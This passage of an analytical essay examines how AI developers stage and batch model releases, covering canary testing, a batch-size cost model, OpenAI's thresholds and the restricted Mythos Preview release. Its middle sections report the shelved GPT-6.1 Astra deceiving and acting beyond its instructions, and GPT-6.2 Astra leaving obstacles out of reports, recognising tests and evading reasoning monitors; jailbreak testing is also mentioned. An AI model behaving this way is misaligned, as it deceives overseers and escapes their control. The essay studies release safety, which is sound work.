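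Frequent releases, however, leave less time to watch each one. Google notes that a team that releases daily cannot run a week-long canary if it runs only one at a time. Suppose a company finishes ten changes a month, and its 1% stage covers a million conversations a day. If it releases the changes one at a time, it can watch each for three days, enough to rule out harms more common than about one in a million conversations. If it bundles them, it can watch the bundle for 30 days and lower that limit to about one in ten million. The company can also keep watching each single change after releasing it to everyone, which reduces the advantage of bundling, but by then a rare harm would reach far more people.

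### Where the comparison with AI fails

Staged rollout works best when failures are easy to detect. A web server returns an error code when a request fails, but a chatbot's harmful advice looks like an ordinary answer. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the small group of users who tried the flattering model liked it, so a measure based on their approval would have supported the release.

The statistics are also valid only if the first users resemble the rest. Google warns that even in ordinary software, a canary must be large and long enough to be representative, and that some faults appear only under heavy load. The early users of an AI model may be employees, developers or enthusiasts, who know its limits better than most people. Millions of conversations with them without a problem are weak evidence of how the model will treat a frightened teenager or someone in a mental health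 crisis.

People who want to misuse a model are a harder problem, because they can change their behaviour in response to the rollout. They may not be in the first group, and if they are, they may wait for the full release, when they are harder to pick out and the company is less likely to be watching closely.

Even without such tactics, a clean record is weak evidence about misuse. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt at misuse. Three million conversations then include about 30 attempts. If none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is about 3/30, or 10%. The attempts also aren't independent. One person who finds a way around the safeguards can publish it, and every later attempt may then succeed.

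Some harms take longer to appear than any plausible first stage would last. A person might come to depend on a chatbot over several months, or make a bad medical decision whose effects show up a year later. Other harms appear only when many people have the model. A small group of users can't show what happens to a school system when most pupils have a new tool, or to an online forum when most of its posts are machine-written.

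The new version can also harm the control group. If early users send convincing scams to people who still have the old version, comparing the two groups understates the harm.

A company can't roll back a model once it has published the weights, because people keep their own copies. It also can't reliably limit the weights to 1% of the public, because anyone in that group can pass them to everyone else.

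A company that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through its own servers and look for problems there. This precaution is useful but leaves part of the risk untested, because people who download the weights can train away the model's safeguards. On its own service, the company can prevent this or at least monitor it. It therefore has to rely much more on what it learns before publishing the weights.

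### When staging matters most

Surveyed experts did not rank staged release among the most important protections. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk, including disruption of critical sectors and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One measure was "deploying powerful models in stages", which meant starting with few users and applications and widening access as monitoring increased confidence in the model's safety. It also required a stage in which the model ran only on the developer's servers before anyone published the weights.

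Staged deployment was not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues identified as priorities, which included independent pre-release audits, pre-release risk assessments, and safety incident reporting. The experts may still have considered it useful, because the list depended partly on how often they chose each of the 27 measures among their preferred ten. Uuk and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that companies would carry out each measure well, which favours testing before release because a thorough assessment leaves less for the first users to discover.

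The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. This makes evidence from real use more valuable, and a staged release lets developers collect it while few people are exposed.

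How much a staged release helps depends on the size of the capability jump and on how close the model is to a dangerous ability. If a new model is only slightly better than ones already on the market, someone who wants to do harm gains little from it, so delaying access for most users by a few weeks prevents little misuse. Staging can still catch ordinary faults, but the reasons for it are then much the same as for any other software.

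A small improvement in capability can add a lot of risk when a model is near a dangerous threshold. For example, a model that falls just short of being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon might need only a modest improvement to do so, even one that hardly changes its average score. Developers may also be unsure which side of the threshold their model is on. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A company has a stronger reason to release to a few users first if it lacks reliable tests, a wide safety margin or good monitoring.

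The usual method of choosing a small share of users at random is poorly suited to limiting misuse. One per cent of 100 million users is a million people, and one of them might be enough to cause a disaster. A company can instead choose the first users itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or begin without features that make a model more dangerous, such as letting customers train it further. But the company learns less about how everyone else will behave as it chooses the first users more carefully.

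## The cost of testing each release, and how many small steps can escape scrutiny

Choosing the first users carefully limits the harm from faults that testing misses, but the developer still has to test each release. Much of that testing takes as much effort for a small update as for a large one. Testers have to run the standard evaluations, try to break the model's safeguards and write up the results for the people who decide on release. A company that releases ten improvements together does this work once instead of ten times, which is the strongest practical argument for larger releases.

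### The cheapest batch size

Factories face a similar problem when they decide how many parts to make before resetting a machine. Ford Harris published the standard solution in 1913, and it also applies to AI releases. Suppose a company produces D capability gains a year at a steady pace and releases them Q at a time, which means D/Q releases a year. If each release costs a fixed amount F to test, testing costs FD/Q a year.

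Holding gains back also has a cost, such as lost sales or benefits that users go without. Call it h per gain per year. The stock of waiting gains climbs from zero to Q before each release, so on average Q/2 gains are waiting, at a cost of hQ/2 a year. The total yearly cost is

C(Q) = FD/Q + hQ/2

Larger batches lower the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, −FD/Q² + h/2, equals zero, which gives

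Q = √(2FD/h)

If a company makes 24 gains a year, testing each release costs $6 million, and holding back a gain costs $2 million a year, the cheapest batch is √(2 × 6 × 24 / 2) = 12 gains, or two releases a year. If automation cuts the test cost to $1.5 million, the cheapest batch falls to 6 gains, or four releases a year.

| Gains per release | Releases a year | Holding cost | Total cost if F = 6 | Total cost if F = 1.5 |
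|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1 | 145 | 37 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 51 | 15 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 15 |
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 30 | 25.5 |

At the higher test cost, releasing every gain separately costs six times as much as the cheapest plan, but releasing six at a time costs only 25% more. Fixed testing costs are therefore a strong reason to avoid very small releases, but a weak reason to release twelve gains at a time instead of six.

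Only the fixed part of the testing cost affects the cheapest batch size. Any testing that each gain needs on its own adds the same amount to the year's bill however the company groups its releases. The result also depends on h, which should be the benefit of having a gain in use minus the harm. If the gains are risky enough to cut h from 2 to 0.5, the cheapest batch at the higher test cost doubles to 24.

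The formula leaves out the possibility that harm grows faster than batch size. If harm is proportional to the number of gains in a release, the yearly total is the same however the gains are grouped, and the best batch size doesn't change. But suppose that doubling the batch doubles both the number of faults and the time it takes to trace each one. The harm per release is then cQ² for some constant c, and the batch size with the lowest total cost becomes √(2FD/(h + 2cD)). With c = 0.125 and the other figures as before, it drops from 12 to 6. No study has measured c for AI models, so a company can't use the formula to set its batch size.

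It also treats any cut in F as a pure saving, though a company can cut F by rushing its tests. Suppose one gain in 20 has a serious fault, so 24 gains a year include an average of 1.2 such faults. If a thorough test misses 10% of them and a rushed one misses 40%, rushing lets through 0.36 more faults a year. At $40 million each, these would cost $14.4 million, more than the $12 million the company saves by cutting F from 6 to 1.5.

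### Testing time and release pace

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers to check new models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentioned reports of shorter reviews. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient tests, some of them automated.

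The number of days spent on testing can't settle this dispute, because more efficient tests and rushed tests both take less time. A better check would be to run the short tests on older models and count how many of those models' known dangers they find.

In the same month, OpenAI explained why it wanted faster tests. According to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, advances in reasoning let the company improve models with less training than before. It could therefore release better models more often, and needed tests fast enough to match that pace.

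A company can also decide that a release needs less documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. It was still clearly better than GPT-4o at coding. OpenAI may have run all its usual tests, but without the card outsiders couldn't check how far the model had moved towards a dangerous level of ability.

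By 2026, OpenAI's flagship releases came with much more testing. The contents list of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows more than 60 pages of results on topics such as jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), mental health, deception and monitoring before the chapter on dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, ran some of the tests.

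OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that, given recent results, the company could no longer rule out "Critical" cyber capability, its highest level. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and the system card followed on 3 September. The assessment therefore took at least 25 days, and probably longer, since testing had started before the first announcement.

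The releases nevertheless came quickly. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, described a "breakneck" pace, with GPT-6 Astra early in September, the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month and another Astra planned for October. GPT-6.1 Sol followed, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers new versions of Astra and Sol, appeared on 17 November. That makes at least six models in eleven weeks. The cost of testing evidently didn't make OpenAI wait for large batches, though some of these models were smaller relatives of the flagship and may have needed less testing.

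Much of OpenAI's safety spending also doesn't depend on the number of releases. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) being monitored. That amount rises with use, so bundling releases would not reduce it. Moving research work to more secure systems caused what OpenAI called "great cost and delays", but the company doesn't have to repeat all of that for every model.

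Some per-release costs are lower when the step is small. OpenAI expects most releases to need few new safeguards because they can reuse ones already tested in earlier releases. Those safeguards are more likely to suit a small update than a large one. F is then lower for smaller batches, which weakens the case for batching.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Testing recently stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. On 28 September 2026, a few weeks before the planned launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company saw high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying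 within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done. Gangwar notes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work. Users of the flagship went straight from 6 to 6.2, so if the shelved model would have scored between the two, rejecting it meant that users got in one release an improvement that would otherwise have come in two.

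The effect was probably modest. The public waited less than seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, and users of the cheaper Sol got a 6.1 version in the meantime. We don't know how many of the shelved model's gains carried over to its successor. If OpenAI discarded the training that had made 6.1 deceptive, it may have lost some of the gains too, because developers can rarely separate the good and bad effects of training.

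Rejecting a release enlarges the next one more when batches are already large. If a company carries over everything from a rejected release, the next one has twice as many gains as usual, so a company that usually releases one gain at a time releases two, while one that usually releases 12 releases 24. Commercial pressure to approve the next release also grows with the number of gains waiting.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) advises developers to avoid some of this pressure by not making firm promises to customers or investors about release dates. It also suggests planning other work for the computers in case a training run has to stop.

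The version that OpenAI did release was worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026) lists OpenAI's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card from the blog thezvi. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks at first, and OpenAI only partly made up for this by changing which requests the model refuses.

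Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned already, so a similar score offers little reassurance. He also expects tests to become more misleading and the models' work more demanding over time. If so, a constant score means that safety is falling behind.

### How small steps add up

Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a sudden decline, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but can miss a slow one. Suppose a model scores 60 on some measure of dangerous ability, the danger line is at 100, and the company orders a full review only when a release adds more than 5 points. Ten releases that add 4 points each would bring the model to the line without a review, while one release that added all 40 would trigger one. Large releases have an advantage here because they are harder to mistake for minor updates.

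Small changes are also harder to measure, as in the earlier example of user complaints. A company that releases ten updates, each raising the complaint rate slightly, might not detect any one of the increases. If it has kept the version from ten releases ago, it can compare the newest model with that one and detect the total increase much more easily. A slow trend can go undetected in a series of short comparisons, as the examples of OpenAI's goblins and Google's automated canary checks showed.

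The steps may also involve different abilities. Shevlane and colleagues expect the most dangerous situations to combine several, such as deception, long-term planning and hacking. If three releases each moderately improve a different one of these, a reviewer who looks only at what is new in each release may never consider the combination.

A product update can let people use an ability the model already had, even if the update doesn't look like a capability gain. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of requests a customer can send per hour. Programs that run the model as an autonomous agent had kept stalling at the old limit. With the higher limit they work properly, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a series of incremental updates could bring new risks if a company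 doesn't assess each one before release.

Comparing new models with rivals' models can shift the standard in the same way. Suppose two companies start at 50 on the same measure of danger, and each allows itself to release a model up to 2 points above the other's latest. If they take turns and use the full 2 points each time, the most dangerous model scores 70 after ten releases, although no release scored more than 2 points above a model already on the market.

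Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but they could still fall to just above the level of its least careful competitor.

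### What sets off a new assessment

Whether small steps can add up unnoticed depends on what a company compares each one with. OpenAI's basic rule uses fixed capability thresholds. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards don't already address. The size of the last step doesn't matter, so accumulated change counts, provided that someone notices how close the model is to the threshold.

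The framework's examples are less strict. They include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but incremental updates only if the increase in capability is "unexpectedly significant". A series of small, expected improvements would not meet that description. The company also needs some test to find out whether an increase was significant, so it can't use this rule to decide whether to test at all.

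A footnote exempts versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from a model it has found to be below the "High" threshold. These versions ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. It is unclear whether the exemption also covers a version made from another exempt version. If it does, OpenAI could release a long series of small changes on the basis of one old assessment. The exemption no longer applies to the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models are well above that threshold in cybersecurity.

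"Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework, so a model that has reached it has no higher threshold to reach. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra are both rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the next model could be much more capable and still get the same rating. OpenAI does test each frontier model again and has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient for its abilities, but no threshold marks how far beyond "Critical" the model has gone. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change this, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

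European rules add a check by date. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has companies assess severe risks and report on their models to regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows it. OpenAI updates a model's report if it has reason to believe that the original grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is due, and sees no need for one in any of these cases:

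- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update of the report.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the code.

The first case handles accumulated change well. OpenAI measures changes from the last update of the report, so six small changes that are material together would require a new one. The second case is reasonable if the next model gets its own full report, but a company that releases a stronger model every few weeks could keep putting off the report on an older model that people still use.

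The third depends on which model is used for comparison. If each exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, the standard would drift. The code limits this drift by requiring that the reference model either completed a full risk assessment itself or was on the market before the code appeared. Small differences therefore can't accumulate from one exempt model to the next, although a company may still choose among several reference models.

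OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. It runs them "from time to time", so the company decides whether a small update gets even these tests.

Earlier policies had more explicit rules for accumulated change. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed. It had to do a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. If each release raised effective compute by 50%, the fourth would pass the fourfold threshold, since 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these documents.

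### Ways to count accumulated change

The simplest way to keep the baseline from drifting with each release is to fix it. Several of OpenAI's thresholds do this by naming a year. For biological and chemical weapons, the *Preparedness Framework* measures how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. For AI research, "High" means the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A company can't pass such a test by showing that its previous model was nearly as helpful.

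Thresholds fixed to a 2021 baseline become harder to use over time, because fewer people work with only the tools of 2021. Some definitions can also change in meaning while their wording stays the same. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity refers to attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and what counts as reasonable changes as defences improve.

A cumulative trigger, like the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy, is useful below the threshold. The company does a new assessment when the total change since the last fully assessed model passes a limit, however many releases it took. Compute is a convenient measure of that change, but it can miss gains from new tools or from fine-tuning that uses little compute, which is why the Anthropic and Google rules also included a time limit.

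Rules about testing time can have the unwanted effect of encouraging larger batches. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing frontier models before release. This would keep testers from being rushed, but it would also raise the fixed cost of each release. In the earlier example, doubling F from 6 to 12 raises the lowest-cost batch size from 12 gains to about 17.

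Tests at fixed intervals avoid this, because their cost doesn't depend on the number of releases. Suppose a light test costs 1.5 and adding a thorough one costs 4.5. With eight releases a year, running both tests on every release would bring the total yearly cost, including holding costs, to 51. Running the light test on every release and the thorough one every quarter would bring it to 33. But a dangerous change released just after a thorough test could be in use for almost three months before the next one, so the company would still need a rule for ordering one early.

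OpenAI already divides its tests in roughly this way. Before release, it runs automated tests on every model that the *Preparedness Framework* covers, with warning scores set in advance. If the results are worrying or unclear, the company's safety advisers can ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a high score on the automated tests doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, so these tests are better for ruling dangers out than for confirming them.

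Frequent testing would also give a company several chances to catch the same danger. If a cheap test misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time and the misses are independent, it would miss the ability in three releases in a row less than 1% of the time. But a model that recognises the test and hides its ability could pass all three times, and GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessor did. More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. With 24 releases a year and a 5% false-alarm rate, a company should expect about one unnecessary in-depth investigation a year, which is manageable as long as staff still take the alarms seriously.

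Assessors who stay at a company between releases may notice trends that separate tests of each release miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside research groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site and independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors with such access could compare a model with versions from several releases earlier, including unreleased models such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

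## Sudden arrival, overhang and time to adapt

Small releases can add up to a danger without anyone noticing, but a large release gives people outside the company less time to respond. Users have to learn what the new model gets wrong, software makers have to fix the flaws it can find, and regulators have to decide whether their rules still fit. Writers on AI often discuss this risk of sudden change as a problem of overhang, but they use the word for at least four different things, and batching creates only one of them.

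### Four meanings of overhang

"Overhang" most often means unused computing power. Chips keep improving, so if developers stop training larger models for a few years, the next one can draw on all the hardware progress made in the meantime. An older usage refers to how little computing power it takes to run a model compared with training it. According to a comment on the AI Impacts blog, one training run could take the world from a point where nobody has an ability to one where anyone with the weights can run many copies of a model that has it.

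Models already on sale can also have unused potential of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that AI agents could solve harder tasks when it let them use more computing power in a test.

Overhang can also mean algorithms that nobody has tried yet. A better training method can work on existing chips as soon as someone discovers it. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats software, hardware and investment as separate overhangs and argues that reducing one means increasing the others.

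In a third sense, overhang is publicly available AI capability that few people have learned to use. A model may be on sale for months before hospitals or law firms change how they work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the view that people will adopt AI as slowly as earlier technologies, and that each advance will have to wait until the previous one is widely used.

The fourth kind is finished ability that a company holds back. Batching creates this kind because the company holds the first gains in a batch until the last are ready. The other three can build up however a company groups its releases. Finished ability can also take effect much faster, because a finished model needs only servers and approval to release it, while unused chips still require a training run and an untried algorithm still has to be discovered.

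### Which arguments about pausing apply to batching

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Many of the arguments about overhang come from the debate that followed, so they concern a halt in development rather than a delay in release.

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that making AI safe depends on tight feedback loops, in which researchers observe how a system behaves and correct it, because nobody gets a complex system right the first time. A pause would limit them to studying models no stronger than GPT-4. Meanwhile, if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Ending the pause could then cause a sudden jump in AI ability, leaving little time for corrections.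 Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, similarly warned that abilities could rise "almost overnight", and that a longer pause would make the jump larger.

The hardware argument doesn't apply to batching, because a company that holds back finished models keeps training new ones. The feedback argument applies in part. Belrose expects that if progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next. A company that batches can still do this, since its own staff have every generation. But independent researchers, security teams and public institutions see only the models before and after the batch, so they can't learn from the ones in between.

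Belrose also argues that suddenness is a matter of degree, and that even a partly sudden rise in ability is significantly riskier than a smooth one. If that is right, it counts against large batches even when they fall far short of a leap to superintelligence. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on a similar idea, that society can learn from each step while the stakes are still low.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that progress would not catch up quickly after a pause. AI development needs chips, algorithms, supporting tools and concentrations of skilled people. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these, and developers would have to complete many of the missing steps in sequence. According to the post, developers are unlikely to use up a large overhang within a few months. Safety researchers would lose much time only if it happened about that fast.

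This reply works for pauses but not for batching, because with batching the developer has already done the work and only the users still have to catch up. They may need months to build a new model into their business, and the developer may not have enough servers for everyone. These limits slow some users more than others. A criminal group can start using a new tool the same day, while a hospital first has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators.

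The same post examines a choice similar to that between batched and incremental release. Suppose ability can rise by one point in each of ten periods, or stay at zero for nine and then rise by ten. The post argues that the case for steady growth, which is that it gives people more time with strong models, rests on three assumptions: that danger starts at ten points and not at seven or two, that all ten points would otherwise arrive at once, and that what people learn from weaker models still applies to dangerous ones. The second is true by definition for a batched release, but the case for small steps also depends on the other two, which remain open.

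### The search for past overhangs

If overhangs regularly caused jumps, other technologies should provide examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. The search found no clear case of a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as war or regulation, and then caught up quickly when the obstacle was gone.

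The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very rapidly for two years, but did not quite return to the old trend before stalling again. Optical cables recovered more fully after a pause, but the cause was technical, because one generation of cable needed three changes to work together before it could replace the last.

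One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Commenters on the same post on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, considered whether the US navy between the world wars was another example, but found no similar pattern in the navies of the other great powers. AI Impacts concluded that a hardware overhang was plausible but shouldn't be the default expectation.

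The search is weaker evidence about batching, since it looked for technologies that stopped developing, not for finished products that their makers withheld. The closest case to a withheld product is the land speed record. Engineers had developed jet engines during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. Once they could, it took another five years for someone to break the record. That suggests even finished technology can be slow to take effect. But few people were trying to build record-breaking cars, and installing a jet engine in one is much harder than signing up for a new AI model.

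### An example with doubling ability

Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that a company's best model doubles in ability every four months. After a year it is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as able. The company can release each doubling when it is ready, in three steps of 2x, or release everything at the end of the year in one step of 8x.

| Month | Best model inside the company | Public model, three releases | Public model, one release |
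|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Both plans reach the same capability, but the batched plan leaves the public with a weaker model for eight months. Suppose also that computer security defenders need three months to adjust to each doubling and can handle only one at a time. With three releases, they are one doubling behind for three months after each release, and then have a month to spare. With one release, they are three doublings behind for three months, two behind for the next three and one behind for three more. Adding up how many doublings behind they are each month gives 9 for the incremental plan and 3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 18 for the batched one.

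Suppose the company stages access, giving defenders each gain when it is ready and releasing the whole batch to the public in month 12. By then, defenders have adjusted to the first two doublings, and only the last remains. The total falls to 3, which is lower than if the company released each gain to defenders and the public at the same time. The company can lower the total further by keeping the steps small and giving defenders each one four months before the public.

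| Plan | Furthest behind (doublings) | Total (doubling-months) |
|---|---|---|
| One release to everyone in month 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Three releases to everyone, in months 4, 8 and 12 | 1 | 9 |
| One public release in month 12, with each gain going to defenders when ready | 1 | 3 |
| Three public releases, each four months after defenders get the gain | 0 | 0 |

The results in the last two rows are better because defenders get a head start, which the company can provide without bundling releases. Defenders without early access don't benefit directly, and under the batched plan they still face three doublings at once. If defenders needed six months to adjust to each doubling, they would fall steadily further behind even with releases every four months.

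The assumed rate is close to one measured rate. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security) reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model released after a year's wait could handle tasks about 5.9 times as long as its predecessor could. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, the increase would be 2.8 times. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, and a model that can handle tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous.

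### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic finished a model that went well beyond this trend in cybersecurity and decided not to release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, would go to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

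Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

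#### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of the flaw). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

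The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, serious flaws on public record were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also paying for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In a trial by the maintainers of curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though this code library was already heavily audited and had been through several AI scanners. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and better judged which flaws mattered.

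AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* likewise called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* argued that the model was on trend given its larger size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a threshold beyond which its hacking ability was frightening. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* also described a threshold effect. These readings are compatible, because a model can arrive seven months early on a smooth curve and still be the first that can do something dangerous.

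Much of this jump probably came from training a larger model, which a company can't easily release in parts. But Anthropic may have had some choice. Epoch AI also examined scores for an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. Releasing that version first would have split the jump in two, if Anthropic could have made an unfinished model safe enough to sell.

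The models released to the public, meanwhile, showed only ordinary progress. On Anthropic's general index, Claude Opus 4.7 was about one point above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, announced nine days earlier, was about 5.8 points above that trend, or roughly five months ahead. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated what it could build, though in this case the company had announced the stronger model.

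#### From restricted access to general release

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic reported that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

A week later, on 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as its first Mythos-class model for general use. The same underlying model went to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.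 Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers also caught some harmless requests.

A public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on any request) in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later suspended and then restored access to both models, which it could do because they ran on servers it controlled.

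Anthropic had also used a smaller release to prepare for this one. When it announced Glasswing, it planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, while 4.7 and 4.8 did. This is one of the clearer practical benefits of incremental release. The company could learn from an ordinary model how often its classifiers got in the way of honest users before it relied on them for a dangerous one.

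The classifiers let Anthropic release a large improvement in writing, science and programming to the public while withholding most of the improvement in hacking. A developer can therefore limit one dangerous ability without delaying the other gains. But if someone finds a reliable jailbreak, the withheld hacking ability becomes available all at once, and the safeguards will have created an overhang themselves.

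### A threshold between two releases

AISI provided the sharpest example of a sudden change on 1 December 2026. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. The task was to find a route and break in without human help.

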